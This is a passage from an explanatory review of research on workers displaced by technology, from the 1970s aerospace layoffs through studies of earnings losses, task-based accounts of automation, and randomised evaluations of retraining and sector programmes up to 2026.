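A belief held by only a minority of employers can still keep people out of many jobs, and hiring managers may not admit to a prejudice on a questionnaire. But overspecialisation is the more serious finding. Employers who fear that an engineer will leave can be persuaded otherwise, but they have good reason to prefer someone who has already done the work they need, such as designing a paper mill.

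Many of the engineers Green interviewed feared that a new career would waste their education and experience, and they believed that society would soon need their expertise again. Melvin Stevens, a 57-year-old engineer, took a job with a state highway department a year after North American laid him off. He told Time that he still considered himself unemployed because he was no longer in aerospace. Green also estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the unemployed professionals would need more help than any existing or proposed scheme offered. He thought they lacked the skills, attitude or motivation to compete for work, though after a year or more of rejections it would be hard to tell low motivation from discouragement.

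### Retraining that led to jobs and retraining that did not

The auditors looked up 20 people who had finished a course qualifying them to teach high school mathematics. Two were teaching mathematics, eight had other jobs, eight were unemployed, and the auditors could not trace the other two. Yet one of the largest school districts in Los Angeles County had 25 vacancies for mathematics teachers, which the Van Nuys employment office did not know about. Two of the three offices in the audit had also stopped looking for jobs for people as soon as they started a course, and resumed only if the graduates got in touch again.

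In Van Nuys, officials were recruiting engineers for a course in business programming when 33 qualified programmers in the area were already looking for work. The officials stopped recruiting after the auditors pointed this out. Training with an employer worked somewhat better. Of 60 people in the auditors' sample who had completed it, 38 still had their jobs, 15 did not, and the other 7 could not be traced.

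Retraining courses run by the National Society of Professional Engineers did far better than the rest. From July 1971 to March 1972, the Society's research teams studied which other industries could use aerospace skills, including health care, pollution control, food and transport. They estimated how many jobs each might offer and suggested what an engineer would have to learn. They projected about 55,000 new jobs by the end of 1975. The Society then ran courses for 11 of these industries. By January 1973, 302 of the 329 people enrolled had found work, most in the occupation they had trained for.

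GAO called these results impressive, and 92 percent is a high rate. But the audit mentions no comparison group, and the organisers may have picked the strongest applicants, as those in Bridgeport had. The courses also reached fewer than 1 percent of the people who registered with the programme. The 55,000 jobs were only a projection, and a few hundred graduates could find vacancies even if tens of thousands could not.

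Still, the Society had studied each industry before it designed the training, whereas with the mathematics course, the Van Nuys office did not know that nearby schools needed teachers. Weber thought a definite job would persuade people to enrol, and it seems also to have mattered for what happened to them afterwards.

### What the engineers' society offered

In March 1970, a year before the federal programme began, the AIAA opened an employment workshop in Los Angeles for members who had never needed to look for work. The workshops were free and met one evening a week for three weeks. When the American Institute of Physics described them in February 1971, they were open to professionals from any field.

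Each session began with a talk, and then participants split into groups of six to eight, each with a volunteer counsellor whom the AIAA had trained for six to eight hours. On the first evening, they talked about being unemployed and learned how to make their money last and write a résumé. On the second, they went over everyone's résumé and application letter. On the third, they acted out a job interview and discussed it.

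By early 1971 there were workshops in 14 cities, and the Department of Labor was paying for an expansion to 36 areas under a $154,000 contract. The workshops were cheap, but they did not find anyone a job. Greene (1972), in *Communicating with the engineer who becomes unemployed*, reported significant changes in participants' attitudes and motivation. Those changes probably helped people who had been waiting for their old employer to call. But interviewing better does little to increase the total number of jobs, and when nine engineers want the same job, it mostly changes who gets hired.

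Unemployed engineers in Huntsville also formed Associated Engineers, which marketed its members' skills and gave employers a place to interview them. Some former employers helped too. Lockheed's Georgia division ran a placement programme, and Boeing advertised its surplus staff in the *Wall Street Journal*. Ware cites research in which displaced professionals kept a more positive attitude when their old employer made an honest effort to help them relocate.

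### Preparing before the next layoffs

The federal programme started about three years after the cuts and did not finish its study of other industries until March 1972. The auditors recommended that the Department keep a plan ready so it could begin such studies as soon as an industry got into trouble. Department officials wanted to go further and set up a permanent national system for any large group of displaced workers. Sweden's job security councils, which date from about the same time, were permanent.

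Thompson (1975), in *Programs To Aid Unemployed Aerospace Professionals*, treated the aerospace schemes as a test of how well government and business could help people forced to change careers in mid-life. Sound evaluations of mid-life retraining were rare at the time. The schemes' results favour training for known vacancies over general job-hunting in a depressed area, but most of the evidence comes from small samples and job counts without comparison groups.

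Gilinsky (1971), in *How Shall We Employ the Technically Trained?*, expected the problem to return because advanced industries had kept up with new technology by replacing older, experienced employees with new graduates. He wanted universities to teach mainly fundamentals, and engineers to alternate between work and study throughout their careers. That might have reduced the overspecialisation Ware found. But employers had paid well for narrow expertise, so an engineer with broader skills would probably have earned less during the boom. Software developers would face the same choice between broad and narrow skills when particular tools went out of use.

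## 1980–2020: measured losses of displaced workers and the task account of automation

The officials who ran the aerospace programmes counted how many engineers found work, but could not say how much those engineers would have earned in their old jobs. American surveys in the 1980s asked people about lost jobs, but people are less likely to mention a job loss the longer ago it happened, and they probably leave out the mildest ones. In the early 1990s three economists used state earnings records instead. They found that five years after experienced workers lost their jobs in mass layoffs, their yearly losses still equalled about a quarter of their former pay. Economists have since tried to explain why the loss is so large, and how much of it comes from computers taking over tasks once done by people.

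### The Pennsylvania records

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, followed a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. The state collected each worker's earnings from employers every quarter for its unemployment insurance system, so the study did not depend on anyone's memory. Because the records also showed how many people each firm employed, the economists could identify workers who left between 1980 and 1986 while their firm was closing or had shrunk by at least 30 percent from its late-1970s peak. A few may have quit or been fired for poor work, but most had probably lost their jobs because the firm needed fewer people.

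Everyone in the study was born between 1930 and 1959 and had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Such long-serving workers made up only about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally. The comparison group was equally long-serving workers who stayed with their employer through 1986.

The comparison group matters because displaced workers also lose the raises they would have received in their old jobs. People who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year from 1974 to 1979, in 1987 dollars. In 1986 they earned $19,759, about $2,100 less. Over the same period, the average for workers who kept their jobs rose by about $3,100, from $24,672 to $27,767. If the displaced workers would otherwise have had the same rise, losing their jobs cost them about $5,200 in 1986, more than twice the loss that a before-and-after comparison shows.

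This method, called difference-in-differences, is reliable only if the two groups' pay would have moved in parallel without the layoffs. That assumption looks reasonable here because the pay gap stayed roughly constant until a year or two before the layoffs.

For the full sample of 6,435 displaced workers, the average loss, estimated with a more detailed model, was 40 percent of 1979 earnings in the first year after the layoff and 27 percent in the fifth. Earnings stopped recovering after about the third year. They had begun to fall about three years before the layoff, partly because struggling firms sent workers home for weeks at a time. Studies that use pay just before the layoff as the baseline therefore understate the loss.

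| Group | Loss in first year (% of 1979 earnings) | Loss in fifth year (% of 1979 earnings) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 39 | 26 |
| Women | 45 | 32 |
| Born in the 1930s | 36 | 26 |
| Born in the 1950s | 50 | 32 |
| Primary metals, including steel | 58 | 40 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 43 | 29 |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 18 | 3.5 |
| Laid off in Pittsburgh, 1982 | 50 | 34 |
| Laid off in Philadelphia, 1985 | 28 | 19 |

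Jacobson and his co-authors estimated that if the losses continued until age 65, they would be worth about $80,000 per worker at the time, and that no more than a quarter of this, $20,000, came from the period when people were still looking for steady work. Most of the loss came from years of lower pay in the next job, which unemployment benefit does not cover because it stops when someone finds work.

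The younger workers lost a larger share of their pay because they had earned less to begin with, while the dollar losses were similar across age groups. The economists excluded workers born before 1930 to avoid confusing layoffs with early retirement, so the study cannot show what happened to workers who lost their jobs at around sixty.

The economists also left out the roughly 25 percent of departing long-serving workers who never again had earnings in the Pennsylvania records. Some had moved to another state or started a business, and others never worked again. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points.

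Employers might also have chosen to lay off their least productive workers, whose earnings would have fallen behind anyway. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), a more technical paper by the same economists, allowed each worker's earnings to grow at a different rate, which made the estimated losses slightly larger. People who left firms that were not making large cuts recovered within three to five years. This supports the view that the mass layoffs caused most of the damage, although many of the people who left the other firms had probably done so by choice.

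Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a job, especially in the west of the state, where unemployment passed 10 percent. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) summarize the wider research as showing that displaced workers still earn 10 to 15 percent less than expected fifteen years later, a smaller loss than the Pennsylvania figure. Displacement may also harm health. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched earnings records of Pennsylvania men to national death records from 1980 to 2006 and found higher death rates among those who had lost their jobs.

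None of these figures measures the effect of new technology alone. The Pennsylvania records did not include the reasons firms shrank, and imports and recession, as well as new technology, closed steel mills.

### What the old job had been paying for

Specific skills may be only one reason an experienced worker's old job paid more than her next one. She might have found, after years of looking, a job that suited her unusually well. The firm might have paid above the going rate because it had a strong union or wanted to keep its staff. Or it might have underpaid her when she was young and promised to make up for it later.

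The kind of help that is useful depends on why displaced workers lost earnings. A course might replace a lost skill, but it cannot restore the wage premium that a steel company paid all its employees.

Neal (1995), in *Industry-Specific Human Capital*, used surveys of displaced workers to try to separate skills tied to a firm from skills tied to an industry. Long service in the old firm raised workers' pay in their new jobs if they stayed in the same industry. Those who changed industry lost more pay, and the loss grew with their experience and length of service. Skills useful only in the old firm would not explain this pattern. Knowledge of the industry therefore probably accounts for part of the higher pay of long-serving workers, which economists had often attributed to firm-specific skills.

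The Pennsylvania results agree only partly with Neal's. Five years after losing their jobs, manufacturing workers who had found work in the same narrowly defined industry were losing 17 percent of their former earnings. Those who had moved to a different manufacturing industry were losing 19 percent, and those who had left manufacturing were losing 38 percent. This pattern fits better with the findings of Poletaev and Robinson, who repeated Neal's analysis with American and Canadian data and concluded that the skills that matter are broad ones used in many industries. But workers did not leave manufacturing at random, and some probably left because no factory would hire them.

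Even workers who found a job in the same industry had earnings losses of 17 percent, so something about the old employer must have mattered too. Union pay cannot be the only reason, because losses were also large in shops and warehouses, where few people belonged to unions. The review *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?* likewise concludes that specific skills cannot explain the whole loss.

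*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) used newer records from Washington State to study people who lost their jobs in the recession that began in 2007. These records included hours of work, which Pennsylvania's did not. The workers' earnings fell mainly because their hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover, rather than because they worked fewer hours. The loss of a high-paying employer explained only 17 percent of the lost earnings.

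That average may hide large differences between workers. In *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing*, Helm, Kügler and Schönberg (2022) found that low-wage factory workers lost a lot when they left employers that paid everyone well. High-wage workers lost more because their new jobs suited them less. Losses also grew over time as factory jobs disappeared. A laid-off machine cleaner might therefore gain most from an introduction to another well-paying employer, while a specialist engineer might need a longer search for a job that uses her skills.

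### Measuring the distance between occupations

Advice to move to a "related" occupation is of little use without a way to tell which occupations are related. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, used surveys of about 30,000 German employees each, in which workers reported which of 19 tasks they performed, such as repairing, selling, teaching and planning. They calculated the share of workers in each occupation who did each task, then compared those shares between occupations.

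The example below uses three tasks and invented figures. Each number is the share of people in the occupation who do the task.

| Occupation | Calculating | Repairing | Advising customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Insurance clerk | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bricklayer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

To compare two occupations, multiply their figures for each task and add up the results. For the bookkeeper and the insurance clerk, this gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. Then square each occupation's own figures, add them and take the square root, which gives 0.954 for the bookkeeper and 0.927 for the clerk. Finally:

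distance = 1 − 0.82 ÷ (0.954 × 0.927) = 0.07

The same calculation for the bookkeeper and the bricklayer gives 0.63. The distance ranges from 0, for two occupations with the same mix of tasks, to 1, for two with no tasks in common. On this measure, the bookkeeper should be able to use most of her skills at the insurance office but few of them on the building site.

In the real data, the average distance was 0.24. The two closest occupations were paper and pulp processing and printing or typesetting, at 0.002, and the farthest apart were banking and unskilled construction work. The measure doesn't account for job openings, so a typesetter could be qualified for a job in a paper mill that wasn't hiring. It also gives the same distance in both directions, even though it is usually easier for an accountant to do a bookkeeper's job than the other way round.

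Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 West German men from 1975 to 2001. When the men changed occupation, they usually moved to one much closer to their old one than if they had moved at random, and the moves became shorter as they gained experience. Pay in the old occupation also predicted pay in the new one better when the two were close. The men seemed to know which of their skills would still be useful in a new occupation, and employers seemed to pay for those skills.

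In an earlier draft, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) estimated how much a highly educated worker's wage falls when he loses his job after ten years in an occupation. It falls by about 12 percent if he finds work in a nearby occupation and by about 30 percent if he has to take a job in a distant one. These figures come from a model of how skills raise wages, not from tracking two groups of laid-off men, and they leave out any loss from a job that suits him less well. They still give a union or professional society good reason to find out which occupations are close to the one its members are losing, and which of those are hiring.

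### What computers could take over

The measure of distance does not predict which occupations will shrink, so economists also needed an account of what computers can do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. They traced the idea back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by reading instructions from punched cards. A task can be routine in this sense without being easy or dull for a person. Most people find it hard to add up a long column of figures correctly, but the task is routine because its rules are completely known.

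People do many other things without being able to state the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of driving a car. A programmer cannot write instructions for a skill that nobody can put into words. The economists sorted tasks by whether people could state the rules for them and whether they were mainly physical, and made a prediction for each type.

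| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work | Record-keeping, calculation, bank telling: computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people: computers make workers more productive |
| Physical work | Sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace much of the labour | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

A simplified version of their model shows why the same computer can lower one person's pay and raise another's. Suppose a firm uses routine and nonroutine work, and its output is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. Computers and people can both do the routine work. With 100 units of each kind, output is 100, and each unit of work earns 0.50. Computers then become cheap, and the firm uses enough of them to raise routine work to 144 units, which raises output to 120. A unit of nonroutine work now earns 0.60,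 because it is combined with more routine work, while a unit of routine work earns only 0.42, whether a person or a computer does it.

In the full model, some routine workers respond by switching to nonroutine work. They can switch freely and do so whenever the other work pays them better. This assumption is convenient for predicting how an economy's jobs will change, but it leaves out the cost of switching. The losses in Pennsylvania and the German estimates suggest that this cost can be large.

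To test their predictions, Autor and his co-authors combined American employment data with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which Department of Labor staff had rated the tasks in thousands of jobs. They set the scale for each type of task so that the average worker in 1960 scored 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score fell by 8.7 points for routine mental tasks and by 4.3 for routine physical tasks. It rose by 6.8 for analytical tasks and by 11.5 for tasks that involve dealing with people.

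The timing fits the theory quite well. Routine work was still growing in the 1960s, and the industries that later adopted computers fastest did not yet differ significantly from the others in how their tasks changed. From the 1970s on, those industries moved away from routine work faster than the others. But the ratings were rough, and when the economists tried a different set, the link between computers and the decline of routine mental work was clear only in the 1990s.

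The task account could explain about 60 percent of the growth in demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and nearly half of that came from changes in the work people did within the same occupation. A secretary in 1998 had the same job title as a secretary in 1970 but spent much less of her day typing up other people's drafts. Statistics on occupations cannot show this kind of change.

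The boundary between routine and nonroutine work has also moved. The 2003 paper cited driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as tasks that programmers could not reduce to rules. Computers have since learned to do both from examples, and generative AI now does some of the legal writing too.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue that automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. If nothing else happened, continued automation would steadily shrink workers' share of what the economy produces. Two other effects push the other way. The productivity effect occurs because cheaper production raises output, and with it the demand for labour in the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage.

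Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60 percent of it, so total pay is 60. Automation cuts labour's share to 50 percent and raises output to 105. Total pay falls to 52.5. The higher output alone would have raised pay to 63, but the fall in labour's share reduces it by 10.5. With labour's share at 50 percent, output would have to reach 120 to keep pay at 60. A machine only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces is therefore the worst kind for workers, because it displaces as many of them as a much more productive machine would but adds little output.

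If new tasks then add 8 percentage points to labour's share, workers receive 58 percent of 105, or 60.9, which is a little more than they had at the start.

But total pay does not show how the money is divided. The new tasks pay 8.4 of the 60.9. If newcomers do all of them, existing workers share the remaining 52.5, which is 12.5 percent less than they used to earn. Total pay would rise slightly even though most existing workers were worse off. The actual division would be less extreme, because some existing workers would move into the new tasks.

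Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry data to estimate the strength of each effect. They concluded that employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their study because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity growth slowed. They inferred these effects from changes in labour's share within industries rather than by observing people or machines at work. Labour's share can also fall because firms gain market power or move work abroad, so the exact split between the effects is uncertain.

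### New work

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin, Salomons and colleagues (2024) looked for new tasks directly by comparing editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles. Census clerks use the index to classify people's answers, and the Bureau adds titles as new kinds of work appear. The economists found that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The MIT Stone Center's figure of 18 percent is lower partly because it counts only work introduced since 1970.

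Employers sometimes rename old jobs, so a new title does not always mean new work. But renaming is a harder way to explain the change in where the index's new titles appeared. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. After 1980, it was mostly in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A machine operator displaced in 1955 had a fair chance of finding new work in a similar workplace at about his old wage, but by 1995 most of the new work that paid as well required a degree.

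The economists also compared the text of patents with job descriptions. They counted inventions that resembled workers' tasks as automation, and those that resembled an occupation's output as augmentation, meaning that they help workers make more or better things. New job titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmentation, and demand for labour fell in occupations with more automation. The harm from automation has grown since 1980, but the benefit from augmentation has not. Matching words in patents and job descriptions measures technology only indirectly, but the result is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, which used quite different data.

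### Small losses in Sweden's shrinking occupations

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans, Graetz and colleagues, 2023) found surprisingly mild losses among workers in shrinking occupations, where the studies so far suggest severe ones. The economists added up the earnings from 1986 to 2013 of Swedish workers whose mid-1980s occupations later declined, and compared the totals with those of similar people who had started in other occupations. Sweden's unusually detailed records include military conscription test results for many men, so the economists could compare people with similar abilities as well as similar schooling and pay.

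On average, the workers in declining occupations lost no more than 2 to 5 percent of their earnings over those 28 years. They earned slightly less while employed, worked for somewhat less time, and spent more time unemployed or in retraining. For people who had started among the lowest earners in their occupation, the average loss was 8 to 11 percent.

Sweden's job security councils and retraining may explain part of the difference, but they cannot explain all of it, because the research institute SNS found that mass layoffs are costly in Sweden too.

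The studies differ mainly in whom they followed. Everyone in the Pennsylvania group had left a firm in serious trouble. Most people in a shrinking occupation never go through a mass layoff, because they retire, change jobs before losing the one they have, or stay on as their colleagues leave. Suppose 15 of every 100 workers in a declining occupation lose a quarter of their earnings and the other 85 lose nothing. The average loss is then 3.75 percent, well within the Swedish range, even though a 25 percent loss would be ruinous for some of the 15.

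The studies also measure losses over different periods. The Pennsylvania figure is the loss in the fifth year after a layoff, while the Swedish figure covers 28 years, many of them before the occupation had shrunk much. A worker on steady pay who loses a quarter of it for the last 10 of those 28 years loses only about 9 percent of their total earnings over the period.

The speed of job loss probably matters as well. A typist whose occupation shrinks over 25 years has time to learn office software and become an administrator, often with the same employer. A steelworker whose mill closes has to find a new job at once, in a town where thousands of others are looking too. The difference between Pittsburgh in 1982 and Philadelphia in 1985 shows how much local conditions can add to workers' losses. Sweden's mild result is therefore a guide to slow decline, and may be little help in predicting AI's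 effects if employers adopt it within a few years.

### Why a layoff makes technological change expensive

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, help explain how a change that does little harm to people who keep their jobs can do so much harm to those who lose them. They used the text of US online job advertisements to measure how quickly each occupation's requirements were changing, particularly how often employers asked for computer and software skills. They then compared the earnings of people who had lost jobs in fast-changing and slow-changing occupations.

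Technological change accounted for about 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss, whether or not technology had caused the layoff. A draughtsman might lose his job because his firm went bankrupt, and then find that other firms now wanted people who could use design software he had never learned. He would have to look for work in other occupations that still used his old skills, which usually paid less.

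A worker's skills may lose value for ten years before a layoff lowers his wage, and if his firm survives, he might never notice. An employer that introduces new software usually teaches it to the existing staff, who already know the customers and the product, and does not make them reapply for their jobs. Someone who is laid off has to meet the new requirements all at once, while competing with younger people who learned the software at school.

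The 45 percent estimate covers American workers in a period when job advertisements moved online, and employers do not always insist on the skills they list. By this estimate, more than half of the loss has other causes, such as losing a generous employer or a job that suited the worker well. Still, it gives people in changing occupations a reason to learn the new tools while they are employed, when their employer may pay for the training.

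## 1980–2026: evaluations of retraining and wage insurance

People who have lost their jobs have no employer to teach them new tools, so governments and charities pay for much of their retraining. For a long time nobody knew how much it helped, because early follow-up studies, such as New York's in the 1960s, had no comparison group. In the 1970s American researchers began to assign places in some programmes by lottery. The gains they have measured since are mostly small, though a few programmes have produced much larger ones.

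### Why researchers use lotteries

People who sign up for training differ from people who do not. They may be more determined or have a relative who can look after their children, and programme staff tend to admit applicants whom employers are likely to hire anyway. Suppose a course has no effect, and 70 percent of determined jobseekers find work within a year, compared with 40 percent of the others. If all the determined ones enrol and none of the others do, graduates will still be 30 percentage points more likely than non-participants to find work.

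Comparing trainees' earnings before and after a course is just as risky, because people usually enrol soon after their earnings fall. Economists call this fall the Ashenfelter dip. For example, a warehouse clerk who normally earns $10,000 a quarter might drop to $6,000 when her hours shrink, take a course and then earn $9,000. The course appears to have raised her pay by $3,000, but she might have recovered to $9,000 without it.

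In a randomised trial, staff recruit more suitable applicants than they have places for and choose among them by lottery. The winners and losers are then similar on average in motivation and luck, so any later difference in earnings comes from the offer of a place, apart from a margin of error that shrinks as the groups grow. Researchers compare all the winners, including those who never attended, with all the losers. If 500 winners earn an average of $20,800 and 500 losers earn an average of $20,000, the offer raised earnings by an average of $800. If only 400 of the winners and none of the losers took the course, it raised the earnings of those who took it by an average of $1,000. In practice some losers find another course, so a trial measures what a programme adds to the help available elsewhere.

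In 1986 Robert LaLonde tested how well researchers could estimate a programme's effect without randomly assigning people to it. He took a randomised trial of a programme that gave disadvantaged people temporary jobs, and replaced its control group with people from national surveys. The usual statistical corrections for differences between the groups often produced estimates far from the trial's own.

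### What the American trials found

The largest early trial tested the main federal training programme of the late 1980s with about 21,000 applicants in 16 areas. Adults earned modestly more afterwards, but young people did not. *A meta-analysis of government-sponsored training programs* (Greenberg, Michalopoulos and Robins, 2003) combined 31 evaluations of 15 voluntary programmes that ran between 1964 and 1998. Women gained most, and men's gains were quite modest.

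These programmes mainly served poor people, many of whom had never held a steady job. Trials with displaced workers are rarer. *Back to Work* (Bloom, 1990) reports on one in Texas. Help with job search raised earnings, more for women than for men, and adding classroom training brought no clear further gain.

In the summer of 2026, David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, reviewed 56 randomised American studies. Their main conclusion was that existing retraining would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic published the review, and its own model extracted data from the studies. The company has an interest in how the public judges AI's effect on jobs, though this conclusion is not convenient for it.

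Roodman and Massenkoff found that offering someone a training place raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government recovers more than half its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly break even once the trainees' own gains are included. Workshift, a publication about education and work, reports slightly lower averages from the same review, of about 2 points and $800. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), an independent check, covered 40 programmes for unemployed workers and found that they raised the chance of getting a job by 2.6 points.

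Much of the $1,000 may come from those extra jobs. If 2.5 more people in every hundred have work, and each earns $25,000 a year, the average rises by $625. That would leave only about $375 to come from higher pay for people who would have found work anyway.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) describes the earlier record more bleakly, saying that past trials found no statistically significant improvement. But most single trials are too small to detect a gain of this size. If yearly earnings vary between people by about $15,000 (one standard deviation), a trial with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about $1,300. It would usually miss a true gain of $1,000, which researchers can detect reliably only by pooling many trials.

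The average gain is small compared with what a displaced worker loses. Someone who earned $50,000 and now earns a quarter less has lost $12,500 a year, and a $1,000 gain replaces 8 percent of that. The comparison is imperfect because the people in these trials were mostly young or poor and took courses of about six months to become nursing aides, welders or IT support technicians. The review leaves out community colleges, where much American retraining takes place, and warns that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to recover their former incomes.

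Danish research on courses is more encouraging. According to Chicago Booth's *How Should We Help Workers Exposed to Offshoring?*, Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Mette Rasmussen found that classroom training may be the best option for the workers most at risk of losing their jobs. Denmark spends as much as 2 percent of its national income on this kind of help, so its courses may be better than the American ones.

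### How a sector programme works

A few American programmes have raised earnings by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, far more than the average programme. Nearly all of them are sector programmes, each serving one growing industry.

The organisers first look for an industry, such as health care or information technology, that pays well without requiring a four-year degree and cannot fill its vacancies. They ask employers in that industry what a new recruit must be able to do, and then screen applicants. Many programmes require reading and mathematics at the level of a 14- to 16-year-old, and turn away people whose drug use or unreliability would worry an employer. Trainees learn the trade, earn a certificate that firms recognise, and practise skills such as managing their time. Counsellors help them with problems outside the classroom. At the end, staff refer graduates to the employers who helped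 to plan the course.

Project QUEST began in San Antonio in 1992 and supports community college students training for health care and similar fields. Year Up gives low-income young people who have finished high school six months of training, then a six-month paid internship at a company. According to the research centre J-PAL, Year Up trainees earned $38,484 more over the first five years, or about $7,700 a year, and the programme cost $23,135 per trainee. Straight Talk on Evidence, which reviews trials, puts the cost at $28,200, of which employers paid 59 percent. That left about $11,500 per trainee for public and charitable funders to pay, less than the average cost of the programmes in the 2026 review.

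The screening does not bias these results, because the lottery includes only applicants who have already passed it. But it does limit who the results apply to, since a programme that works for people who read well and turn up on time may not help those it rejects.

### Why the best programmes raise pay

In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2020) attribute the gains to programmes getting people into better-paid industries and occupations. Their evidence comes mainly from WorkAdvance, a trial of one model at four organisations. Moving to better-paid work can raise earnings far more than working extra months can. If half of a programme's trainees move from $15 an hour to $20 and work 2,000 hours a year, trainees' average earnings rise by $5,000, even if no more of them are employed.

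Katz and his colleagues suggest that these people didn't get the better jobs by themselves because they lacked skills they could prove and carry to another firm, and because barriers keep women and people of colour out of well-paid industries. An employer who cannot judge an applicant without a degree may reject them, but a certificate and a referral from a trusted programme make hiring them less risky.

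The theory of training also explains why firms leave others to pay for widely useful skills. An employer that pays for them may lose the worker to a rival. Holzer (2025), in *Workforce Development in the US*, notes that a firm still has some reason to train its staff if it knows more about them than rivals do, because it can then keep them for less than they are worth. A recognised certificate removes much of that advantage by showing rivals what the worker can do, so firms have the least reason to pay for the skills that help workers most in the job market.

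The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gains. The programmes combine screening, teaching, counselling and contacts with employers, and because the lottery was for the whole package, it is unclear which part produced the gains. A programme without the expensive parts might therefore not produce the same gains.

### The failed copies

Per Scholas, which trains people in New York for IT jobs, produced large gains in two separate trials, so its success is unlikely to be luck. P/PV's *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* reports the earlier trial, which covered three organisations. But the later trial, WorkAdvance, tested the same model at Per Scholas and three other organisations, and MDRC, which evaluated it, concluded that providers still needed to learn how to make the model succeed more consistently.

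Project QUEST has had a similar history. The Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement, in the Rio Grande Valley, modelled itself on QUEST. Its students completed more certificates and associate degrees than the control group, but after three years they were not earning significantly more. In Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?*, the economist Harry Holzer argues that higher pay will almost certainly follow, because such qualifications usually raise it. He may be right, but QUEST's supporters would have predicted the same for many courses that failed.

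Even the original programmes have had mixed reviews. In 2021 the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that grades research on education, found that Year Up raised earnings only in the short term and that QUEST had no effect on them. Holzer objected that the graders had pooled QUEST with two of its Texan imitators, missed newer reports and looked only at results from the third, fifth and seventh years. He is right about the pooling and the missing reports, one of which found that Year Up's gains were still large after five years. His case for QUEST is weaker, because he counts results that pass only a looser test of statistical significance, and because fixing the years in advance stops researchers from picking the ones that look best.

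Several things could explain why copies of successful programmes disappoint. Roodman and Massenkoff think it takes years to win employers' trust and to learn which skills a region will need. A new organisation can copy a timetable in a month, but it needs longer to build a relationship in which a hospital manager calls when she has a vacancy. AEI's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* stresses stable funding and close adherence to the original model, which requires somebody to write down what the successful programmes do. Chance also plays a part. If funders test twenty programmes and copy the one with the largest gain, they have probably picked one that was partly lucky, and the copy will do worse even if its staff do everything right.

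A larger programme also needs more vacancies. A trial cannot measure whether trainees took jobs that other people would otherwise have got. This hardly matters with 50 trainees in a large city, but with thousands it could cancel much of the gain.

### Two studies of the federal system

Most Americans who turn to the government for retraining go to a job centre funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, not to a programme like Year Up. About 500,000 people a year take part in the Act's schemes for laid-off workers and poor adults. Around 200,000 of them get training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million. That is $2,500 each, less than a fifth of what the programmes in the randomised trials cost per person. Voucher holders must choose from more than 75,000 courses without comparable figures on how former students have done.

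Two recent studies of this system seem to contradict each other. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examined people whose previous occupations involved many tasks that AI could do. In the revised version, training raised these workers' earnings by roughly $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and roughly $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. (The August 2025 version gave an average of $1,470 over the whole period.) Jacobs and Canedy found that 45 percent of participants with usable records returned to their previous industry and 27 percent to their previous occupation, and that few moved to less routine work. They concluded that the system cannot support large movements of workers between industries.

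| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1.9 million periods of training, 2012–2024 | About 23 million periods of participation, 2017–2023, few with any training |
| Compared with | Similar workers who had only job search help | The participant's own previous job |
| Outcome | Earnings per quarter | An index of pay and routine work |
| Result | Large gains, especially after 2020 | Slightly higher pay, almost no change in routine work |

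The two studies cover different people. Only about 5 percent of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's records received any retraining. The rest had lighter help, such as advice on looking for a job. People who have learned no new trade can be expected to return to their old one, so the 45 percent figure provides little evidence about what courses do.

The studies also differ in whether they use a comparison group. Hyman and his co-authors matched each trainee with a person who had similar earnings and a similarly exposed occupation, and who sought help in the same year but received only job search assistance. If both had suffered the same fall in pay beforehand, this Ashenfelter dip should cancel out. Jacobs and Canedy have no comparison group. They compare each person's job before and after, and acknowledge that the rise in pay they find may be only a recovery from a bad year.

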